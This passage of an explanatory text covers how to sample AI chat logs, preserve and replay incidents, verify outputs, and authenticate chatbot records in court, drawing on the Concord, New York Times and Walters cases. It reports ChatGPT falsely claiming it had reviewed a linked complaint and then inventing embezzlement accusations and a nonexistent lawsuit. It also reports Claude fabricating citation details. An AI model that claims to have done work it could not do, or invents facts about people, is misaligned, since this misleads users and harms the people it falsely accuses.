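At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins between 5% and 25%, and Chen accepted margins between 10% and 50%. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose about 11.3%, near the strict end of the overlap. The court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) therefore required 5 million prompts paired with Claude's answers.

Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format citations in Chen's declaration, and Claude gave a real article a false title and false authors. The lawyers said a manual check had missed the error. The citation was in a paragraph defending the 25% margin. The judge struck out that paragraph and wrote that the episode had damaged the declaration's credibility and influenced the decision.

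The order calls for a stratified sample, which means dividing the records into groups and drawing at random within each. Half the pairs had to come from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it. This design is good for comparing the two periods, because each half should contain about 150 lyric requests and have a margin of about 16%. But it over-represents the shorter period, so an estimate for the whole six months has to weight the two rates:

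p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prevalences before and after the lawsuit, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares of all records that fall in each period. Suppose the first half of the sample contains 200 lyric requests and the second half 100. Pooling the two halves gives a prevalence of 0.006%. But if traffic was steady, the earlier period accounts for only 15% of all records, so the weighted prevalence is about 0.0046%.

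The weights also make the estimate less precise. With steady traffic and the assumed prevalence in both periods, the margin of error for the whole six months would be about 14%, rather than the 11.3% in the order, which applies to a simple random sample of the same size.

### Random samples and keyword hits

Anthropic also produced about 15,000 pairs by searching the six months of logs for the roughly 500 songs in the lawsuit. For songs with distinctive titles, the publishers wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics", while Anthropic wanted only records where the two appeared within 5 words of each other. The court set the limit at 20 words. The number of hits therefore depends on the search rule as well as on what users did.

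A keyword search can prove that a particular output occurred, and the number of hits confirmed by people is the minimum number of such outputs in the dataset. The search cannot give a rate, because it may have missed an unknown number of relevant records. A random sample can give a rate with a margin of error, though it will probably miss any particular incident.

A dispute over the two sets arose in the autumn of 2025, when the publishers planned to argue that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics did not work. In May, the court had refused to make the publishers hand over their undisclosed test prompts. In October, it ordered them to disclose three figures for the random sample: how many pairs came from them or their agents, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had not.

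Those figures could greatly affect an estimate of ordinary use. The publishers had disclosed 4,659 pairs from their own investigation. If all of these fell within the six months, in a dataset of 500 million, a simple random sample of 5 million would include about 47 of them. If they all came from the 27 days before the lawsuit, which the court's design samples more heavily, the court's sample would include closer to 160, more than the 150 lyric requests expected in that half of the sample.

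Anthropic wanted the same three figures for the 15,000 keyword hits. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), it argued that it needed the "denominator" for any successful prompts that the publishers cited. Forty prompts that produced lyrics would be strong evidence of weak guardrails if the publishers had tried 50, but weak evidence if they had tried 4,000. The publishers answered that the hits were not a sample, that the figures could mislead, and that Anthropic might use them to identify the publishers' prompts. They said they would rely on other users' records in that set, not on their own.

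The judge granted Anthropic's request but barred it from asking about the figures in depositions, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The publishers were right that the figures could mislead. A search for lyrics is more likely to find an answer that reproduces a song than one that refuses to, so the success rate among keyword hits would probably be too high, which would make Claude's guardrails look worse than they were.

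The company can also combine a keyword search with a random sample. Suppose it searches its 100,000 summaries of the Marsh case for words such as "forged", gets 400 hits, and confirms that 45 contain a false accusation. Staff then read a random 3,000 of the other 99,600 summaries and find no accusations. At 95% confidence, the search missed at most about 100, so the total is between 45 and about 145.

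### From prevalence to harm rate

The 0.006% in the Concord case is a prevalence, the share of all records that contain a lyric request, not the probability that Claude reproduces lyrics when someone asks for them. Suppose 300 of the 5 million records contain lyric requests, and Claude reproduced lyrics in response to 60 of them. The prevalence of reproduced lyrics would be 0.0012%, but the rate among lyric requests would be 20%. The publishers could cite the 20% as evidence of weak guardrails, while Anthropic could cite the 0.0012% as evidence that such outputs are a tiny part of Claude's use.

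Even the 20% is an average over many songs and wordings. To find the harm rate h of one prompt, an investigator needs the prevalence π of harmful answers to that prompt among all records, and the share s of records that contain the prompt:

h = π / s

Suppose the lawsuit assistant handles 10 million requests a month, of which 100,000 are the Marsh prompt. The 50 false accusations make up 0.0005% of all records, which is their prevalence. The prompt makes up 1% of records, so its harm rate is 0.0005% / 1%, or 0.05%, which is 1 in 2,000. If the prompt made up only 0.01% of records, the same prevalence would mean a harm rate of 5%. Outsiders cannot tell these two cases apart if the company publishes only the overall prevalence.

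Finding s can be difficult because the logs have to show which requests gave the model the same full input. If they store only what the user typed, the result is an average over different inputs.

The investigator also needs to know what counts as one record. Anthropic's sample consists of prompt-output pairs, but a log may store whole conversations. If the assistant's 10 million pairs belong to 2 million conversations, and no conversation contains more than one accusation, the prevalence per conversation is 0.0025%, five times the prevalence per pair.

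A judge's false flags can outnumber its correct ones in logs, just as in test runs, so people need to recheck everything it flags. For a single known prompt, checking every record that contains it is more efficient than sampling the logs at random. The 100,000 Marsh summaries contain all 50 accusations, while a random sample of 5 million of the month's records would contain about 25.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

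In the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, the parties fought over whether logs still existed, who could read them and how large the sample should be. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT repeats their articles. In a motion for sanctions, the news organisations say the Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, including any containing "hallucinations or misinformation" (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

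On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025). The order covered temporary chats and API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). A company that builds a legal assistant on another company's model may therefore have the only remaining logs after a month.

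OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI reports in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it later restored users' control over their chats, and that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The News Plaintiffs say they requested 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step.

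OpenAI then resisted handing over the full 20 million. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that the company proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. That would have exposed far fewer users, but the news organisations could not have checked what the search missed. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed, and refused to reconsider. The judge found the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Wang and the Times had both pointed to Anthropic's 5 million pairs, but OpenAI maintains that Anthropic's decision set no precedent.

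Removing identifying details can also make logs less useful as evidence. OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Even if a redaction removed only Marsh's name, a reader could see that ChatGPT had accused an architect of forgery but might not know which court papers to check. The California court took a narrower approach, allowing Anthropic to replace other users' names and email addresses with pseudonyms. Investigators could still see which prompts came from the same person, and Anthropic had to keep a key to identify users if necessary.

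In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The News Plaintiffs filed their motion for sanctions on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, including more than a million conversations already selected for the sample, which it replaced with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, although these two figures add up to nearer 9%. They also allege that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages.

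A loss of this size can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose a rare output appears in 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, or 0.006%, with a margin of error under 6%. If the output was three times as common in the 10% that OpenAI replaced, the true rate would be 20% higher than the rate in the sample. A larger sample from the surviving logs would not reveal the difference.

The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They still want to use it themselves for examples of how ChatGPT works, but not as a representative sample. They also want the court to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying. According to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI rejects the accusations, citing user protection and fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

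OpenAI's page on the case lists court orders from August and October 2026 but no decision on these sanctions. As of early November, the court also had not decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful. Rijo (2026) reported then, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment.

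## Preserving and replaying an incident

A random sample of logs will probably miss any one incident, so investigating a single false accusation depends on what people saved at the time. Suppose the lawsuit assistant gives a user a summary that falsely claims Daniel Marsh forged a safety certificate. The record may be split among the user, the deployer that offers the assistant, and the host, which is the company whose computers run the model (often the model's developer). Some evidence disappears within weeks, and some exists only if the deployer chose to record it.

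### The first hours

The order of the steps matters, because an early repair or a careless rerun can destroy what a later step needs.

1. The user copies the whole conversation as text, takes screenshots, and notes the time and time zone. The user should not delete the chat or question the assistant about the error in it, since each new message changes the input for the answers that follow. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.
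2. The deployer finds the request in its logs, copies the record and suspends any automatic deletion. It also saves the hidden instructions and settings as they stood, before an engineer edits them to fix the problem.
3. The deployer asks the host in writing to preserve its own records, and quotes the request identifier. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, with the same legal exception, which the New York preservation order triggered in 2025.
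4. The deployer calculates a hash of the saved files and sends it to someone outside the company. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. If the company kept the hash to itself, it could edit the file and calculate a new one.
5. Only then does anyone rerun the prompt or repair the product.

The request in step 3 may return nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company keeps no prompts or responses from eligible API customers after processing a request. Anthropic, by contrast, required businesses that wanted its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to accept 30 days' retention as of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A legal assistant handles confidential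 papers, so its deployer has good reason to want zero retention. A deployer with zero retention needs to keep its own logs, because nobody else will have any.

### What to save

| Evidence | Why it matters | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the exact output | Earlier messages are part of the input, and every later check needs the exact text | User and deployer |
| Hidden instructions | One changed line alters every probability | Deployer |
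| Retrieved documents and memory notes, as text and not only as links | A page about another Marsh may explain the accusation, and pages change | Deployer; the user may see links |
| Tool calls and their results | The model may have repeated a false result instead of inventing one | Deployer, or the host if it runs the tools |
| Exact model version | Another version has another harm rate | Deployer sees a name; the host knows what ran under it |
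| Decoding settings, such as temperature and top-p | They determine how often unlikely words appear | Deployer, for those it set; the host, for the defaults |
| Seed | It fixes the random draws | Deployer, if it sent one; otherwise only the host, if it kept one |
| Serving software, chip type and numerical precision | They affect rounding | Host |
| Time | It links the user's copy to the logs and to any update | All three |
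| Request identifier | It picks out one request among millions | Deployer and host |

A user can therefore save what appeared on the screen but little of what caused it. A deployer receives more information. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states that each answer through that interface comes with an identifier, a creation time and a model name. OpenAI also returns a separate request identifier, recommends that deployers log it, and lets them supply their own. The lawsuit assistant could show such an identifier beside every summary so that a complainant could quote it.

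Deployers can also request the log probability of each output token, although support varies by model. These values are worth storing because they come with the original answer and can't be requested afterwards. If the record shows that "forged" had a probability of 0.0005, investigators know that the output was rare and that a handful of reruns is unlikely to reproduce it.

### Exact and statistical replay

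Exact replay means rerunning an incident under the same recorded conditions to obtain the same text. A match shows that the recorded model, input and settings do produce that output, so the record is at least internally consistent. A mismatch is much less informative, because the record may be false, it may lack one line of the hidden instructions, or other traffic on the host may have changed how numbers were rounded.

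A tiny difference is enough to make a replay diverge from the original. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again amid other traffic, with 512 tokens per answer. The first few hundred tokens were usually identical, and some answers matched throughout. But after the first differing token, most answers matched the originals at almost no positions. Someone who tried an exact replay of the Marsh summary might get the first two paragraphs word for word and then an accurate third paragraph, even though the model did produce the false accusation in the original run.

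Statistical replay means rerunning the prompt many times to estimate how often the harmful output appears. It works without the original seed and despite rounding differences, but it requires the same full input, so investigators should feed in the saved documents rather than search for them again. The estimated rate applies to those conditions. If the accusation appears, the model can write it, which strongly supports a complainant who could hardly have guessed the same invented crime. It does not prove that the model wrote it on the day in question. The complainant may have run the prompt 2,000 times and reported a result that no ordinary user ever received.

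The reruns must also use different seeds, as in any repeated test.

### How little a few failed reruns weigh

When a fabrication is rare, failed attempts to reproduce it, like those in Walters v. OpenAI, give almost no reason to doubt the complainant. At a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance that none of n independent reruns repeats the accusation is 0.9995ⁿ, so a company that tries the prompt 20 times will miss it 99% of the time, even if the report is true. To have a 95% chance of seeing the accusation again, the company needs about 5,990 runs, which would cost about $300 at 5 cents each.

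Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about the complaint. Suppose that if the report is false, the model never writes the accusation, so all reruns are certain to be clean. Then

odds after the reruns = odds before × 0.9995ⁿ / 1

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two explanations predict the result. The table starts from even odds.

| Clean reruns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the report is true |
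|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.990 | 49.8% |
| 100 | 0.951 | 48.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.606 | 37.8% |
| 5,990 | 0.050 | 4.8% |

Twenty failed reruns move the probability by a quarter of a percentage point.

Clean reruns are stronger evidence against a report if the failure rate might have been high. Suppose investigators think a true report is equally likely to come from a prompt that fails half the time or from one that fails once in 2,000 runs. Twenty clean reruns practically rule out the first, because a prompt that fails half the time would pass all twenty only about once in a million attempts. The likelihood ratio is about 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495, so a 50% probability that the report is true falls to 33%. Further clean reruns make little difference until there are hundreds. The company can fairly conclude that the prompt does not fail often, but it cannot conclude that the complaint is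 false.

#### After a model update

All of this assumes the reruns use the model that answered the complainant. Suppose the host has updated it since, and there is a 60% chance that the update removed this fabrication and a 40% chance that it left the rate unchanged. If the report is true, the chance of 5,990 clean reruns is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.62. Those clean reruns lower the probability that the report is true to only 38%, compared with 4.8% for the same test on the old model. If the update certainly removed the fabrication, the likelihood ratio is 1 and investigators can learn nothing about the complaint from reruns, however many they do.

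An updated model may also produce the accusation even if the old one never did. The host should therefore keep the old version running for investigators. Anyone who reports a failed rerun should give the model version, the date and the number of attempts.

### Checking a saved text against the model

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a saved text without thousands of reruns or a perfect replay. The method is called Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. At each position in the saved text, a checker with a trusted copy of the model works out which token that copy would have picked with the same seed.

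Most current serving software draws tokens by a different procedure from the one with segments between 0 and 1, though the probabilities come out the same. It adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total:

total for token i = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number, which the seed determines. In the Marsh summary, "missed" has a score of 8.0 and "forged" has 0.57. Suppose the recorded seed gives "missed" a random number of 0.2 and "forged" a very rare 9.0. At temperature 1 the totals are 8.2 and 9.57, so the trusted copy also picks "forged", and the gap between its choice and the saved word is zero. With another seed the random numbers might be 0.5 and 0.3. The totals would then be 8.5 and 0.87, so the trusted copy would pick "missed" and the gap would be 7.63.

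The checker feeds in the prompt and the whole saved text at once, so the copy scores each token given the saved tokens before it. A rounding difference at one position can't change the text that follows, as it can in an exact replay. Processing a saved text is also much faster than generating one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on different chips and software. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the configuration was right. To measure how well the method detects a wrong one, they used a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For the largest model, across a mix of hardware, it performed as follows:

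| What was wrong | Tokens checked | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 100 | 0.9999 |
| Model compressed to 4-bit numbers | 300 | 0.9993 |
| Working memory compressed to 8-bit numbers | 3,000 | 0.9976 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.77 |

A 300-token summary is therefore long enough to reveal a wrong seed or a heavily compressed model, but not a small change in temperature. When the hardware matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the subtlest of these faults.

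For an incident, the gap at the disputed word may be more informative than the average over the text. In correct runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about 1 token in 100,000 had a gap above roughly 4.3, excluding tokens that the copy's filters would have removed. A gap of 7.63 at "forged" would suggest an edited text, a different model or a software fault. Karvonen and colleagues cite one such fault, a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. But they did not test texts with a single altered word, so this use of the method still needs an experiment.

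#### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the model would write this text with this seed, so someone who can choose the seed can produce misleading evidence. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a dishonest complainant with access to the model would need to try about 2,000 seeds on average to get an accusation. A dishonest company could much more easily find a clean summary to put in the log instead, because almost any other seed yields one. Both texts would pass the check. The seed is good evidence only if somebody recorded it at the time in a form that neither side could later change.

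The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on closed ones such as Claude or GPT-6. Outsiders also need the host's sampling procedure, unless the temperature is zero.

An open model can give different answers on different hosts. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five public services hosting Llama 3.1 8B, all at temperature zero. Groq's answers were close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Investigators should therefore reproduce the host's configuration rather than just download a model with the same name.

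A companion method, Activation-DiFR, has the host save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activations while the model generates text. It detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens and needs no seed. But it cannot show that the model generated the text, because anyone can run their own text through the model and record the fingerprint.

### Matching hashes

If the computation is perfectly repeatable, a run can be checked by comparing two hashes. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system built this way. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, software package, driver version, chip type, decoding settings and seed. The host runs it, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and output, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of both. If someone disputes the result, independent checkers rerun the request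 in protected hardware. If fewer than two-thirds of them get the same output, the host loses money it has deposited.

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, for 10,000 runs in all, and every hash matched. Varying the batch size by 20% made no difference. No hashes matched between H100 chips and older A100 chips. The hash covered the model's scores as well as its words, and the scores differed by about one part in ten million, which changes the hash even when the text is identical. An investigator who needs matching hashes must therefore find the same type of chip, perhaps years later. Hardware faults can also cause mismatches. The team had unexplained ones until it turned on error-correcting memory.

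Neither side can alter the receipt once it is published, so neither can later substitute a different seed. However, a hash can't restore a lost text, and a complainant who has only a screenshot may not be able to reproduce the exact spaces and line breaks needed to match the hash.

Hashes and Token-DiFR cannot establish who saw the text. An output filter may have removed the accusation after the model wrote it, or the user may have closed the window before it appeared. Evidence that someone saw it has to come from the deployer's delivery records and from witnesses. The two methods also do not test whether Marsh forged anything, since a false accusation would pass both as easily as a true one.

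### The cost of repeatable output

Exact replay requires batch-invariant serving, which is slower. Thinking Machines Lab's first demonstration had a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. That average covers the two faster of three variants, on one model with 8 billion parameters, and individual tests ranged from 24% to 46%. The third variant was 45% to 55% slower.

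SGLang's deterministic mode also applies to every request on the server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed repeatable output. Total speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second because all 11 had to use the slower routines.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate text quickly as usual, then checks the tokens in groups of a fixed size so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the program discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected text. The user receives only checked tokens. In the same test of 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of ordinary speed. When every request needed repeatable output, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. These tests, too, used a single model with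 8 billion parameters.

LLM-42's saving depends on knowing beforehand which requests will need to be replayed. Nobody can predict which of 100,000 summaries will contain the accusation, so the deployer would have to request repeatable output for all of them. LLM-42 would then help mainly where the legal assistant shares its servers with less sensitive products.

EigenAI's reported overhead is much lower, at 1.8%. But Alves and colleagues measured it in batches of eight on a different engine, so the figure doesn't show that SGLang could achieve the same.

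For most deployers, storing the full input, the output and the seed is a better first step than making computation repeatable. The stored output already records what the model wrote, and Token-DiFR can check that output despite ordinary rounding differences, without slowing down the service.

### What current software and services offer

As of late 2026, the main open-source serving programs offer repeatable output, but operators have to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. The feature may reduce speed. It runs on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and the tested models include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

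SGLang also leaves its deterministic mode off by default. It now has instructions for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. The original post had left that design for future work. When the mode is on, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. An investigator who kept that default could rerun the Marsh prompt 5,990 times and get the same summary each time.

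The large commercial interfaces promise less:

- OpenAI's current reference marks the seed setting as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and does not guarantee repeatable output. It also deprecates the system fingerprint. OpenAI described that code in an earlier guide as identifying the combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration, which might change a few times a year. Without it, a deployer has lost a way to notice that an update has undermined its reruns. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* nevertheless still presents the two settings as the way to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.
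- Microsoft offers a seed for OpenAI's models on its Azure service, as a preview and on a best-effort basis. It warns that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable.
- Cohere offers a seed and warns that updates to the model may invalidate it.
- Anthropic warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero.

An outside investigator of a closed model can therefore use only statistical replay, and must rely on the host's assurance that the model has not changed.

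### Agents

An agent is a system in which a model takes actions, such as searching, running code or sending messages, and uses the results to decide what to do next. An incident involving an agent is therefore a chain of steps, and the agent's surroundings can change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal identify several sources of variation and suggest a different control for each. Investigators can freeze the saved context, memory and list of tools, and fix the versions of the rules that turn the model's text into actions. To reproduce the outside world, they need recorded results, snapshots or mock versions of the tools.

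Suppose the lawsuit assistant searches the web before it writes. On the day of the incident, it searched for "Daniel Marsh architect" and opened a page about a namesake who did forge a certificate. A rerun with recorded results works only as long as the agent makes the same requests. If it searches for "Marsh building dispute" this time, the recording has no results for that search. If the agent has a 90% chance of repeating each of ten steps, it would follow the original path in only about 35% of runs.

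The investigator can avoid this by replaying one step at a time, restoring the recorded state before each run of that step. Suppose the agent opens the namesake's page in 1 run out of 20, and writes the accusation in 1 out of 100 runs where it has opened that page. Together these give the overall rate of 1 in 2,000. For a 95% chance of seeing each error at least once, the investigator needs about 59 runs of the first step and 299 of the second, compared with 5,990 runs of the whole task to see both together. The investigator can also use the separate rates to decide what to repair first, which here would probably be the search.

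Replaying steps in this way requires a log of every action and result, including the text of each page the agent read. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that their receipts do not yet include signed records of outside tool calls, although a request can include a hash of documents and tool results that the prompt refers to. If the agent can act on the world, the replay must also use mock tools. Otherwise, an investigator who reruns the agent 299 times with its real email account may send the accusation to Marsh's clients several times.

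## Proving in court what the system said

Suppose Daniel Marsh sues over the summary that accused him of forging a safety certificate. The court will have to decide whether the assistant wrote the accusation, whether the record of it is genuine, who read it, and whether other users probably received it too. The company's log can prove what the assistant wrote to one user. Because one conversation is weak evidence of what everyone else received, Marsh could use repeated test runs to show that others probably received the same accusation. Those runs cannot prove what appeared on any one person's screen.

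### The log in Walters v. OpenAI

In Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case in Georgia, the court had both the user's screenshots and the provider's log. The user was Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site about gun rights and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May 2023 he wanted a summary of a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against Robert Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed in detail, citing the log row by row.

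Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link to the complaint. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access.

| Riehl's request | Already in the conversation | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the accusations in the linked complaint | Nothing | It could not use the internet or read documents |
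| The link alone | The first request and the refusal | An apology, a statement that it had reviewed the document, and a summary about embezzlement by the foundation's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer |
| The link, with a question asking whether ChatGPT could read it | All of the above, including the invented summary | Yes, and the defendant was Mark Walters |

Walters is a radio host and a friend of Riehl's. He had never been the foundation's treasurer or chief financial officer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

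The model received a longer conversation with each of the three requests, so they were not three runs of the same prompt. When it named Walters, its input already contained an invented story about an unnamed treasurer who stole money. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang, Press and colleagues described, in which a model carries its own earlier mistake forward. Walters sometimes acted as a spokesman for the foundation, so the training text may have linked the two.

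Each side's account of the log leaves something out. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) points out that ChatGPT also gave Riehl the complete text of a complaint in "Gottlieb v. Walters", a case that does not exist. OpenAI's statement of facts does not mention that text, and cites nothing between rows 10 and 23 of the log. In another filing, OpenAI objected that Walters had cited only a portion of the transcript. Someone who read only the invented complaint would see a detailed accusation but miss ChatGPT's denial that it could open the link. The judge relied partly on that denial in ruling for OpenAI, according to the order as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025).

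The log could not show what Riehl believed, so the parties needed his testimony. He said he knew at once that the first invented summary was wrong. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, he also said that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. He searched online, found nothing, and asked Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him it was made up. Riehl also emailed Gottlieb screenshots of the conversation but never published the accusation.

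### The attempts to recreate the error

The next day, Riehl and Walters each typed Riehl's inputs into ChatGPT word for word. OpenAI reports that these attempts failed to reproduce the error and that there is no evidence ChatGPT ever repeated it. The brief cites one log for each man but doesn't give the total number of attempts.

The failed reruns could not cast doubt on the original output, because OpenAI's log contained it. They were at most weak evidence about how often the error occurs. If there were only two attempts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 78%. An error that appeared in half of all runs would be absent from both attempts a quarter of the time. As with the Marsh summary, a few reruns will almost certainly all miss the error when its true rate is low.

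The attempts may not have been proper reruns either. When someone types the same requests into a new conversation, the model writes new answers between them, so the later requests follow a different history. A faithful test would load the original conversation through the third request, including the invented summary, and then generate the next answer many times. The brief also cites only rows 3 and 5 of each new log for the inputs. In the original log, those rows hold the first two requests, and ChatGPT named Walters only after the third. If the two men stopped after two requests, they never sent the one that had produced his name.

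The result also depends on what counts as the same error. Suppose the second request produces an invented lawsuit in half of all runs, and the third request names Walters in 1 out of 1,000 of those runs. The accusation against Walters would then appear in 1 out of 2,000 runs overall. Someone trying to recreate the error would see many invented lawsuits, but could still truthfully report that the accusation against Walters had not recurred.

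OpenAI's statement of facts mentions no larger test and no search of other users' conversations. Such evidence might not have changed much in this case, because few people other than Riehl would have had a reason to give ChatGPT a link to a complaint filed that same day. The accusation therefore had little chance of reaching anyone else, however often the same prompt would produce it. Marsh's position is different because users ask about his case 100,000 times a month.

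### Authenticating screenshots, exports and logs

A party that offers a record in a US federal court must show that the record is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that it is. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, describes this standard as low in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. State courts, such as the one that heard Walters, have their own rules, often modelled on the federal ones.

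A user can testify that they saw the text and took the screenshot, since Rule 901(b)(1) accepts the testimony of a witness with knowledge. But editing the text of a web page before capturing it takes seconds, and even an unedited screenshot may omit the messages that led to the answer. If the user had earlier told the assistant to write a story in which Marsh forges a certificate, a genuine screenshot of only the final paragraph would be misleading.

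An export of the whole conversation supplies the missing context, but the user could still edit the file. Calculating a hash when the file is exported makes later changes detectable. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify, without testifying in person, that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. This does not prove that the file was genuine when it was hashed.

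The provider's log is usually the best record because the complainant never controls it. A party can authenticate it under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that made it and showing that the system "produces an accurate result", or can offer a certificate under Rule 902(13). For a chatbot, the logging has to be accurate, even if the accusation it recorded is false. The provider is often the defendant, so a complainant may want to compare the log with a screenshot or an export. If they match, neither side can easily dispute what the chatbot said.

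A company cannot rebut a screenshot just by pointing out that screenshots are easy to fake. Furman cites United States v. Peterson, a 2019 appeal in which the court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A company with its own log can respond much better by producing the conversation.

The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. It does not think the rule is needed yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. Under the draft, a party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated a piece of evidence would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, a stricter standard than the ordinary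 one. The rule would cover a conversation that a complainant forged with another AI system, but not one that the complainant edited by hand. It would not make a genuine ChatGPT log suspect just because an AI system wrote the text.

### Proposed Rule 707

Another proposal, Rule 707, concerns the reliability of AI output rather than its authenticity. The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). On 7 May 2026 it decided not to send the rule forward. It revised the text, which would need another round of public comment, and planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

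The revised draft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, when the same content would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. This would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output.

The rule would therefore not apply when Marsh offers the accusation against him as the statement he is suing over. His case is that the assistant was wrong, so he is not asking the court to trust its opinion. The summary is evidence in the same way as a libellous letter in a libel case.

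Suppose Marsh's lawyers support the claim by using an AI judge to search 100,000 summaries, and call only the technician who ran it. The draft rule would probably cover the judge's classifications, because they resemble an expert's conclusions. The committee's note lists questions for the court to consider, such as whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether its output can be reproduced or audited. It also suggests that validation tests showing a low error rate could help establish reliability. But a low error rate would not be enough when fabrications are rare. At a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, even a judge that wrongly flags only 0.5% of sound summaries raises about ten false flags for every summary that contains a fabricated accusation, so the court would need to know how many flags people had confirmed.

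### Proving that someone else saw it

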